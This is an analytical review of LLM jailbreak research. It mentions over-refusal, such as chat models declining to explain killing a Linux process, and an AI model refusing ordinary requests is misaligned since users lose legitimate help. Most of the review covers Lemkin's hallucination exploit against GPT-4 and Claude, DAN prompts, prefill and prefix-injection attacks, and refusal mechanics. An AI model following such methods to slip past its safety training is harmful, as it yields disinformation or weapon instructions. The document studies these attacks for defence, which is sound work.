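# Jailbreaks that work through hallucination, and whether changes to RLHF can stop them

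## What are RLHF, hallucinations and jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to withhold. The best-known jailbreaks tell the model to ignore its rules or to play a character who has none, as the DAN prompt does. In 2024 Benjamin Lemkin described a different kind, which leads the model to make up text that includes the harmful material. Lemkin also argued that changes to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training models to refuse harmful requests, were unlikely to stop it. Judging that argument requires knowing how a model produces text and what RLHF does to the model.

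### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The early LLaMA models chose among about 32,000. The software running the model then draws one token from that distribution, and the process repeats. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the loop out: from a context c the model produces a first token o₁, the software joins o₁ to the context, and the combined sequence [c, o₁] becomes the input for the second token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

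P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just generated. The first words of a response, called the response prefix, therefore affect everything after them. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue differently from one that opens with agreement, even when both respond to the same request.

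A chat with an assistant uses the same loop. A template flattens the conversation into one sequence, with marker tokens that label each message as the system's, the user's or the assistant's (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The probabilities come first from pre-training, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, the model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert gives a real example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued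 with executive orders, a gambling law and facts about the calendar.

### From base model to assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for turning such a model into an assistant. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps.

The first step was supervised training. Hired labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to predict those responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This step used next-token prediction again, but on much narrower data.

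Next, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between the numbers for two responses to the same prompt gives the log-odds that a labeler would prefer the first to the second.

In the third step, the assistant generated responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also penalized the assistant for diverging from the model produced in the first step. Without this penalty, the assistant can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which only approximates what people want.

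Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. The reward reflects whatever the labelers preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluations. Safety training is any training that developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests. RLHF becomes safety training when the people or models supplying the preferences favour those refusals.

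### What RLHF does to the probabilities

The third step has a precise mathematical form. For prompts x and responses y, training looks for the output distribution p that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the average runs over the training prompts and the responses the model generates to them. The distribution p₀ belongs to the reference model, the one training starts from, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. KL(p ‖ p₀) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far p lies from p₀. It equals the average of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows large when the new model often produces responses that were very improbable under the old one.

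This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to derive a simpler training method:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the sum of p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times a factor that rises with its reward. RLHF reweights what the model could already produce. (The "old" model is normally the one that has been through the supervised step. Writers who speak of the base model here are simplifying.)

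Suppose, for example, that the reference model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time, and that every refusal scores 5β higher than every compliant response. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(5), about 148, so the trained model refuses about 94% of the time and complies about 6%. With a gap of 10β, compliance falls to about 0.04%. It never reaches zero, because a finite reward can only multiply a positive probability by a positive number.

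Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They explain that the penalty is needed because, if training maximised reward alone, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response and lose the variety of ordinary language. The size of β determines how far training goes in that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a very large β keeps the model close to the original, while a β near zero concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring responses that the original model could already produce.

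Korbak and colleagues mention a strict ban that sets the probability of any text containing a curse word to zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The standard RLHF objective has no such ban. For each prompt, it trades reward against distance from the original model, and the rewards come from a learned model that can be wrong about inputs unlike those it has seen.

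The formula describes only the ideal end point, however, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. "Could already produce" is also a weak condition, since a base model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens, so reweighting can make a very rare behaviour the usual one. Lambert generally favours the view that post-training draws out abilities already in the base model, but he thinks it fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models.

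In reinforcement learning, p is called the "policy", meaning the model's probability distribution over outputs. Companies also use "policy" for what they allow and forbid, which is always called the developer's "rules" here.

### How post-training has changed

The three-step recipe describes early ChatGPT better than it describes the models of 2026. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of post-training, which covers everything after pre-training. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking an answer, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. The formula above also applies to this method, since according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* the two methods share an objective and differ only in where the reward comes from.

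Much of the preference data now comes from AI models, though human data is still used. Lambert estimates that one human judgment costs a dollar or more and one AI judgment less than a cent. Written principles often guide the AI judgments. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest large-scale example, a model criticises and revises answers using a list of principles, and a model also picks the better of two answers, guided by such principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment goes further and trains reasoning models to refer to the developer's safety rules themselves. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working before they answer, so they can produce text about the rules before they start the response.

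### Hallucination

A hallucination is output that reads as plausible but has no basis in the facts or in the text the model was given. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that the term has changed since it was introduced and now has different meanings in different contexts. Two of those meanings matter for jailbreaks.

The more familiar kind of hallucination is the made-up fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such errors begin in pre-training, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that these errors persist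 through later training partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

The other meaning of hallucination is text that its supposed source does not support, such as a summary with content absent from the document or a quotation from a report that nobody wrote. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces this sense to older work on translation and summarization, where systems produced fluent text that the input did not support. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. RLHF can therefore reduce hallucination as well as harmful output.

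A hallucinated passage can contain true statements. If a model invents a page of a chemistry textbook, the page does not exist, but the chemistry on it may be correct and possibly dangerous.

The boundary with fiction is less clear. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* counts output as hallucinated when it implies claims that are false according to some agreed reference for what is true. An invented textbook page that the model presents as real falsely implies that the page exists, while a story that the user requested as a story implies no such falsehood. The same paragraph could therefore be a hallucination in one conversation and fiction in another, and with a jailbreak it may be hard to tell which the user has set up.

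### Refusals and jailbreaks

A refusal is a response that declines the request, usually with an apology or a reason. Safety training aims to make a model refuse only harmful requests, but developers have found it hard to separate these from harmless ones. In 2023, some chat models declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. Simply rewarding refusals more heavily risks causing more of this over-refusal.

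The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tricking or coercing a model into outputs inconsistent with its intended behaviour. The paper separates jailbreaks from hallucinations by intent and by trigger. A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get past safety training, whereas an ordinary hallucination needs no attacker and can appear in reply to an innocent question about a birthday. The distinction is sound, but the categories can overlap, because in a hallucination jailbreak the user causes a hallucination on purpose.

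Researchers usually measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful. The rate depends on the requests and on the judge, which may be a person or another model. A lenient judge may count a vague or useless answer that a strict one would reject, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

Prefill attacks follow almost directly from token-by-token generation. The attacker writes the start of the response, and the model continues from it. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, defines them by position. If the assistant's response begins at position p and the attacker fixes the first k tokens, the model generates freely only from position p + k onward. The fixed part may be a short affirmative opening or several sentences of the answer. Either way, the attacker controls the opening words,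 where a refusal would normally start and where, according to research on "shallow alignment", safety training has most of its effect. Researchers can use the same procedure as a test, holding the request constant and changing only the words that the model must continue.

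## What did the 2024 hallucination exploit show?

Lemkin's short paper has two versions. The first, *Removing GPT4's Filter* (Lemkin, 2024), from 16 February, covers only OpenAI's GPT-4. The second, *Using Hallucinations to Bypass RLHF Filters* (Lemkin, 2024), from 11 March, adds Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and a fuller theory of why the method works. The paper's public record has a third title, *Using Hallucinations to Bypass GPT4's Filter* (Lemkin, 2024). Lemkin knew of no earlier exploit that relied on hallucination.

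### How the exploit works

The user gives the model a passage and asks for a part of it that does not exist. A person would see at once that the part is missing, but according to Lemkin, GPT-4 generally did not detect this unless the user asked about it directly. Instead, it made up the missing part. This is the older, source-based kind of hallucination. Lemkin makes a similar distinction, calling it a "hallucination of text itself" as well as of a fact.

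Making up a passage is harmless in itself. Lemkin turns it into a jailbreak by putting an objectionable opening in the prompt, disguised so that the model is less likely to refuse. The request leads the model to start its invented text with that opening in plain language and continue with similar content. In the main example, GPT-4 went on to write election disinformation.

The last step resembles a prefill attack, except that the model itself writes the opening of its response from material in the prompt. The attacker therefore needs only an ordinary chat window.

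### Why Lemkin thinks it works

Lemkin argues that GPT-4 keeps what it learned in pre-training from all its source texts, appropriate or not, and that RLHF can only try to suppress this knowledge. Lemkin calls RLHF "extremely shallow". A language model can predict text in many settings, and on this account RLHF trains it for one of them, with a controlled style and personality. In any other setting, the model goes back to general word prediction and "all its restraint disappears".

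Lemkin moves the model out of the trained setting by asking for missing text. When a model copies or decodes a passage, the passage largely determines what comes next. If the requested part is absent, the model has nothing to copy. Lemkin argues that the model then acts only as a plain text predictor and produces a sentence like those in its training data, which the abstract calls reverting to a "word bucket". Lemkin concludes that simply modifying RLHF is unlikely to stop the exploit, because the prompt never tells the model to override its RLHF training.

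In the February version, Lemkin explained the hallucination differently, as the result of a conflict in which the user asks for something that does not exist but RLHF has taught GPT-4 to obey such requests. On this view, RLHF helps cause the hallucination, because a model trained less to obey might have replied that the part was missing. The March version omits this explanation.

The two explanations don't fit together well. If GPT-4 makes up text because RLHF taught it to comply, then RLHF is still affecting its behaviour when the hallucination begins. Both could be true if RLHF gets the model to start answering and fails to restrain it only afterwards, but Lemkin gives no evidence about when such a change would happen.

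### The comparison behind the explanation

Three small demonstrations on GPT-4 support the account. When Lemkin gave the model ordinary text in disguised form, it decoded the text correctly. When the disguised text was meaningless, it returned meaningless text. When Lemkin asked for a part that the same meaningless text did not contain, GPT-4 invented a sentence.

The last two demonstrations used identical text, so meaningless input alone cannot explain the invented sentence. The request for a missing part appears to have caused it. This is the paper's best-controlled observation, but Lemkin shows only one output for each request, and another run could have gone differently. Lemkin expects that repeating the request in new conversations would produce unrelated sentences that vary in style, topic and appropriateness, but gives no counts.

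According to the February version, GPT-4's answer differed slightly from a correct decoding when it returned the meaningless text, and Lemkin counted this as technically a hallucination too. This makes the contrast between the two requests less sharp because both led to some invention, although only the other request produced a new sentence in normal language.

The comparison also involved no harmful requests, so it gives some evidence about what makes GPT-4 invent text, but none about whether inventing text makes a refusal less likely. The paper does not include the prompts needed to test that. They would be a similar pair with the same disguised harmful opening, one asking for a part that exists and the other for a part that does not.

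### Is the invented text "unconditioned"?

Lemkin's strongest claim about the mechanism is that the invented text is "unconditioned on any instruction or any other text", and even on the model's RLHF training. If x is the prompt and y the invented text, the first part of the claim amounts to

P(y | x) = P(y)

In words, this would mean that the prompt makes no difference to the probability of what the model writes. But when a model generates text token by token, the prompt is part of the context for every token. A particular prompt might still have very little influence, but the exploit's prompt must have a great deal to steer the model towards the harmful subject.

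In the examples, the prompt supplied the opening of the text, and Lemkin changed that opening to obtain election disinformation, terrorist propaganda and erotica. The prompt also set the form of the output, which was continuous prose in some cases and tweets in others, though in one February example Lemkin asked for tweets in a second message. In the conclusion of the March version, Lemkin remarks that a prompt with references to codes might lead GPT-4 to hallucinate a passage about coded messages, and calls for research into how prompts influence hallucinations.

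When the requested part is missing, the prompt still conditions the text but leaves most of the content open. No source passage determines the wording, so the model can continue in many more ways than when it is copying. In the demonstration with meaningless text, the prompt also contained little that could suggest a subject, which would explain why Lemkin expected such varied sentences.

The part of the claim about RLHF would need different evidence. RLHF changes the model's parameters, and the model uses the same parameters to compute every token, whether it is hallucinating or answering normally. The changes could still have little effect on some kinds of text, but testing this would require comparing the trained model's continuations with those of its base model, which Lemkin did not do. GPT-4 also kept following instructions about the form of its output, which suggests that at least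 some of its training as an assistant still had an effect.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for the jailbreak itself is a set of example conversations. The March version displays four harmful outputs, three from GPT-4 and one from Claude Sonnet, and links to the conversations behind most of the others. The outputs include conspiracy theories, extremist propaganda, instructions for making drugs and weapons, and sexual content. Lemkin adds that a slightly modified version of the exploit could produce code for viruses. The third model, Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5, appears only in the abstract, where Lemkin writes that the exploit works on it "to some extent". The paper shows no conversation with it and does not explain what the partial success was.

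The examples show that in early 2024, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet could each produce objectionable text in response to a prompt that never told them to ignore their rules. This matters even if the method often failed, because an attacker can usually try again.

The examples do not show how often the method worked, because Lemkin does not report the number of attempts. If an exploit succeeds 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A patient user could therefore collect successful conversations with a success rate of either 5% or 95%, and readers who saw only those conversations could not tell the two rates apart.

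Other research includes fuller tests. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 320 trials, 80 for each of four kinds of prompt, including a plain harmful request as the control. HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, covers 18 attack methods and 510 harmful behaviours, according to *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026).

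Lemkin's paper does not compare the exploit with plain requests for the same content. Lemkin writes that a model would probably refuse if it saw the objectionable opening undisguised, which is a reasonable assumption, but the paper does not test it. The missing comparison matters most for the milder examples. GPT-4 might have written some of the partisan tweets for a user who simply asked, in which case the exploit added nothing. GPT-4 would almost certainly have refused a plain request for weapon instructions, but Lemkin did not check whether the instructions it invented were correct.

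The claim that the exploit outperforms DAN has a similar weakness. Lemkin says DAN probably could not have obtained a very explicit passage that the exploit got from GPT-4, but does not report trying DAN. Lemkin also did not measure how much each part of the exploit, such as the missing text, the disguise and the harmful opening, contributes to the harmful output.

### When the exploit failed

In February, Lemkin wrote that the exploit "basically jumps over RLHF" and would work for nearly any prompt. In the March version, Lemkin made more cautious claims and described several kinds of failure.

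When Lemkin repeated the exact prompt in the same conversation, GPT-4 refused, but the exploit worked again in a new conversation. Lemkin suggests that once GPT-4 left "hallucination mode", it could detect that the prompt had led it to write something inappropriate, and so it learned to avoid the prompt.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 generates each token based on the text already in its context. At the second attempt, that text included the harmful content in plain language, so the disguise no longer hid the prompt's purpose. The refusal also shows that the exploit had not erased the safety training. GPT-4's parameters were presumably the same at both attempts, and its behaviour changed because the context was different.

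This does not explain why GPT-4 kept writing in the first attempt, when the objectionable opening it had generated was also in the context in plain language. Refusals usually come at the start of a response, so the model may have refused the second prompt because it was starting a new response, whereas the first was already under way. Lemkin's observation fits this explanation but does not test it.

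GPT-4 also failed occasionally in new conversations. Sometimes it replied that it could not decode the text, and sometimes it departed from the instructions in less obvious ways. Lemkin found these failures especially common after a version of the exploit had succeeded, and took this as a hint that OpenAI was keeping some information between conversations, even though Lemkin had turned that setting off. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the same prompt can produce different responses. Without counts, nobody can tell whether failures were more common after successes.

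New versions of GPT-4 generally required changes to the prompt. By 5 March, less than three weeks after posting the February version, Lemkin was using an updated one, and many of the linked conversations came from a slightly outdated version. Lemkin took the success of minor updates as a sign that the exploit still worked. This is reasonable, since that success suggests the weakness does not depend on one particular wording. But a prompt that worked on one release of GPT-4 was not guaranteed to work on the next.

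### Has anyone repeated it?

No published replication of the exploit is known, nor is any test of it on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest known example of independent use is a tool that an anonymous Reddit user built to automate part of the method. Lemkin mentions the tool but gives no results from it.

Later research on how hallucinations and jailbreaks interact did not build on Lemkin's paper either. In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025), Jin, Wang and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had systematically investigated this interaction, and their 45 references do not include Lemkin's paper. They tested different attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models that process images as well as text. Their results may be relevant to whether hallucinations and jailbreaks have a common cause, but they do not show whether Lemkin's method works.

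A replication could exist under another name, since someone may have tested a very similar prompt without mentioning hallucination or citing Lemkin. Iyer and colleagues collected attacks from 932 papers and found that researchers often use different names for the same technique. The most frequently mentioned attack, GCG, which automatically searches for strings of characters that weaken refusals, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. The team also checked its automated extraction by hand and found that the attacks missed by the extraction were mostly lesser-known ones.

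Results from March 2024 are a poor guide to current models. A reasoning model could check whether the requested passage exists. If it found the passage missing and said so, the exploit would fail at its first step. A model that is better at decoding disguised text might recognise the harmful opening before it answers, but that skill could also make the opening easier to use. No published experiment has tested these possibilities on this exploit.

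## How does it differ from role-play prompts such as DAN?

Lemkin's argument about RLHF depends on a contrast with DAN. According to Lemkin, developers can mostly stop DAN by training a model to resist prompts that tell it to ignore its instructions. The hallucination exploit contains no such instruction, so this training would not cover it. DAN's history largely supports the claim about DAN, at least for prompts that developers have already seen.

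### Where DAN came from

DAN stands for "Do Anything Now". A 22-year-old college student who gave his name only as Walker posted the original prompt on Reddit in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said he wanted a model that ignored its restrictions, not one that specifically produced bad content (Getahun, *Breaking ChatGPT*, 2023).

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to comment. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions. By February 2023 they had reached DAN 5.0, which added a game that penalized the model for breaking character.

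Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced how such prompts spread in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks, and grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording. The group containing the original DAN was the earliest and most widespread. It first appears in their data on 8 January 2023 and stopped spreading after October.

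The team then tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred models from answering. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one 99.8%. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 41% of the questions.

That baseline varied greatly by subject. For illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%. For political lobbying, they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, because some prompts caused refusals that the plain question did not. GPT-4 answered 97.3% of the plain lobbying questions. Those questions were milder than Lemkin's disinformation examples, but the figure makes it more plausible that GPT-4 would have written some of his partisan tweets without any exploit.

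### How such prompts fare now

By November 2023, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 had fallen to 10.3%, and the best prompt's rate to 47.7%. The model still answered 41.6% of the plain questions, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been further training or a separate filter. The safeguard seems to have responded more to the wording around the question than to the question itself. Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 85.7%.

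In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of harmful requests to GPT-4 and on none to Claude. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside role-play prompts. Yet Claude answered each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set under at least one of 28 attacks.

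Recent models resist the old templates almost completely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful. Six fixed techniques, including DAN-style role play and several ways of disguising text, succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco does not report DAN separately, but even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 had come from the DAN template, its success rate would have been only about 1%.

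Other attacks that include role play still sometimes succeed. Franco also had a model rewrite each request persuasively, using methods such as role play, hypothetical cases and appeals to authority. This succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase.

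*SHAPE* (2026) reports that role play was generally a greater threat than four other methods when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 models acted as tutors. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) puts the success rate of DAN and persona prompts used alone at 10–20%, but gives no source for the figure. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks.

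Lemkin was therefore mostly right that developers could deal with DAN. The evidence that they can deal with role play in general is weaker, because an attacker can write a new scenario for every request.

### A contest between the prompt and the training

Lemkin describes DAN as "a contest between the strength of the prompt and the fine-tuning". Wei and colleagues had already given a more precise account, which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation.

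Their simplest example is prefix injection, in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The phrase looks harmless, so the model follows the instruction. A refusal is then unlikely to follow, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and refuse in the next sentence. On GPT-4 this worked for 22% of harmful requests. The rate fell to 6% when the team replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, so the choice of phrase mattered.

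DAN uses the same two pressures. It gives many instructions for playing the character, and it asks the model to start its answers with the character's name. But the harmful request is in plain language.

The second way safety training can fail is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to handle an input that its safety training never prepared it to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example is an encoded harmful request. GPT-4 answered 34% of these requests when also told to encode its reply. GPT-3.5 answered only 3%, mostly because it could not decode them.

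The difference is easier to see with an equation. For a prompt x, let s(x) measure how much safety training changes the odds of a refusal:

odds of refusal = odds without safety training × exp(s(x))

This is the definition of s(x), so it holds for any prompt. In the earlier example, s(x) was 5, and training raised the refusal rate from 10% to about 94%.

Now suppose a role-play prompt makes refusal so out of place that the model without safety training would refuse only 0.1% of the time. With s(x) still at 5, the trained model refuses about 13% of the time. This is a case of competing objectives, in which the training raises the odds of refusal as much as before, but the prompt lowers them by more.

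Suppose instead that the prompt is unlike anything in safety training, and s(x) falls to zero. The model then refuses 10% of the time, as it would have without that training. This failure is called mismatched generalization. The two prompts produce similar refusal rates for different reasons, so the success rate alone is not enough to tell which failure occurred.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training or internal workings of GPT-4 and Claude, so they had only indirect evidence for their explanation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines that explanation but still calls it a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood.

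### Where the hallucination exploit fits

Lemkin's exploit fits mainly under mismatched generalization. The model could decode the disguised text, but its safety training probably included few requests to recover a missing part of such text. Lemkin similarly describes the model as being moved out of the setting it was trained in.

The fit is incomplete because the exploit also leads the model to begin its answer with harmful text. As with prefix injection, this opening makes a refusal unlikely to follow. The exploit may therefore avoid safety training at the start of the response and outweigh it afterwards.

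| | DAN | Lemkin's hallucination exploit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user openly ask for? | Answers from a character without rules | Part of a passage, which does not exist |
| Is harmful intent readable in the input? | Yes, the request is in plain language | Only to a reader who decodes the disguised opening |
| Does the prompt tell the model to drop its rules? | Yes | No |
| Where does harmful content first appear? | In the user's request, as a subject to write about | In the prompt in disguised form, then in plain language at the start of the response |
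| What could a developer train against? | Personas without rules and instructions to ignore restrictions | Inventing missing text, failing to check decoded text, and continuing after a harmful opening |

The last row shows why Lemkin expected the exploit to outlast DAN. DAN prompts share wording and structure that a developer can collect and use as training examples, while the exploit has no equivalent instruction to forbid. It does have other weaknesses. For example, a developer could train a model to say that the requested part is missing, which would not require it to recognize any harm.

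### What role play changes inside a model

If role play creates a contest, the model should still detect that the request is harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its four prompts, which did not include DAN, placed each request in a professional setting, such as military intelligence or historical analysis, and left the request readable. Average refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% for plain requests to between 0% and 10.4% with these prompts.

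The team paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that separates the two. If r is this difference for plain requests and δ is the difference under role play, the score is

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

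The dot stands for the dot product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way. A score of 1 means role play leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

When role play removed a refusal, the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of that distinction remained where the answer began. In the later layers of the three models that allowed a full comparison, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the tokens that open the response. When the model still refused, the score at those opening tokens was 0.26–0.30.

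When the team edited the internal states to restore the missing difference at the start of the response, the best settings brought refusals back in every case, which showed that the difference mattered. These first tests used the same requests to choose the edits and to measure them, so they probably overstate the effect. On separate requests, edits that counteracted parts of the role-play prompt still reduced harmful answers, but one kind of edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

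In role-play prompts, the persona contributed less to harmful compliance than the scenario or the task and output instructions. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already had those instructions raised compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to a prompt with both raised it by 12.4.

A persona can have a much larger effect when researchers impose it directly. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) shifted Llama-3.1-8B's internal states towards a compliant persona, and its refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona component in late layers restored refusals, while removing a random component did not. The experiment doesn't show how strong a persona an ordinary prompt creates.

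Developers may have to deal with the persona separately from refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an experiment in which a role-play attack still had a 38.0% success rate after refusal alone was strengthened, and 79.5% after the persona alone was suppressed. Doing both reduced the rate to 17.5%. The model tested does not have the usual transformer design, and the paper found a different relation between persona and refusal in transformers.

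Chowdhury and colleagues did not test disguised requests or hallucinations, but their measurement could help classify Lemkin's exploit. If disguise keeps the model from detecting the harm, the score should already be low at the request. If the score is high there and drops where the response begins, the exploit would look much more like role play.

### Cases on the boundary

Some attacks combine features from both columns of the table. Shen and colleagues found that DAN prompts, the standard form of instruction override, often asked for hallucination by telling the model to make up information it did not have. Wei and colleagues tested requests for invented articles in the style of a named website. These resemble a hallucination jailbreak because the model makes up a document, but the user states the harmful subject openly. An encyclopedia version worked on 38% of harmful requests to GPT-4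 and on none to Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues classified these requests as mismatched generalization, although a user could equally present them as fiction.

Three other attacks have names that suggest a connection with hallucination or unintended output:

- Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RoleBreak*, use "character hallucination" for cases where a role-playing model steps out of its assigned character, which breaks the persona and not necessarily a safety rule.
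- Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Involuntary Jailbreak*, describe an attack that names no harmful subject and leads the model to make up both the forbidden questions and their answers.
- *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* (2024) describes an attack based on "fallacy failure", in which a model gives a true answer when the user asks for a false one.

Only the second attack produces harmful text that is made up, and there the user openly tells the model what kind of text to invent. In fallacy failure, the user asks for a made-up answer, and the danger is that the model gives a real one. Both attacks work without a character like DAN, but they don't depend on the model treating a missing passage as if it existed.

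### A difference of kind or degree?

DAN tells the model to drop its rules and Lemkin's exploit does not, which is the one difference in kind between them. This difference does not divide jailbreaks into two natural groups. A persuasive request might not mention the rules, an encoded request can hide its subject without asking the model to invent anything, and a request for an invented article can hide nothing. As categories, instruction-override prompts and hallucination jailbreaks differ by degree, in how much they rely on outweighing safety training and how much on avoiding it.

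The disguise best explains why training against DAN might miss Lemkin's exploit, but a disguise doesn't have to involve hallucination, and an attacker could disguise a DAN prompt too. If the disguise is what takes the exploit outside safety training, the exploit is most similar to encoded requests, and Lemkin's contrast with DAN is largely between hidden and visible requests.

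## Which part of the exploit does the work?

The disguise may explain why training against DAN would miss Lemkin's exploit, but it does not explain why GPT-4 went on to write new harmful text. Three ingredients could contribute:

- Concealment: the prompt contains harmful text that the model does not recognize as harmful when it processes the input.
- A missing source: the user asks for a passage that does not exist, so the model makes one up.
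- A harmful response prefix: the response opens with harmful text, and the model continues from there.

Lemkin used a missing source, concealment and a response prefix together, so the harmful examples cannot show how much each one matters. Other researchers have tested concealment and response prefixes without a missing source. No known experiment tests a missing source on harmful requests without the other two.

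### Concealment

When a harmful request is in plain language, the signal for a refusal appears early. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) located it with 40 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a harmful request and a harmless one that began with the same words. A model computes its internal state at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so the states within a pair were identical before the word that made one request harmful. The researchers altered the states at different positions and measured how often this produced a refusal. The effect began at the harmful word and peaked in the tokens just after it.

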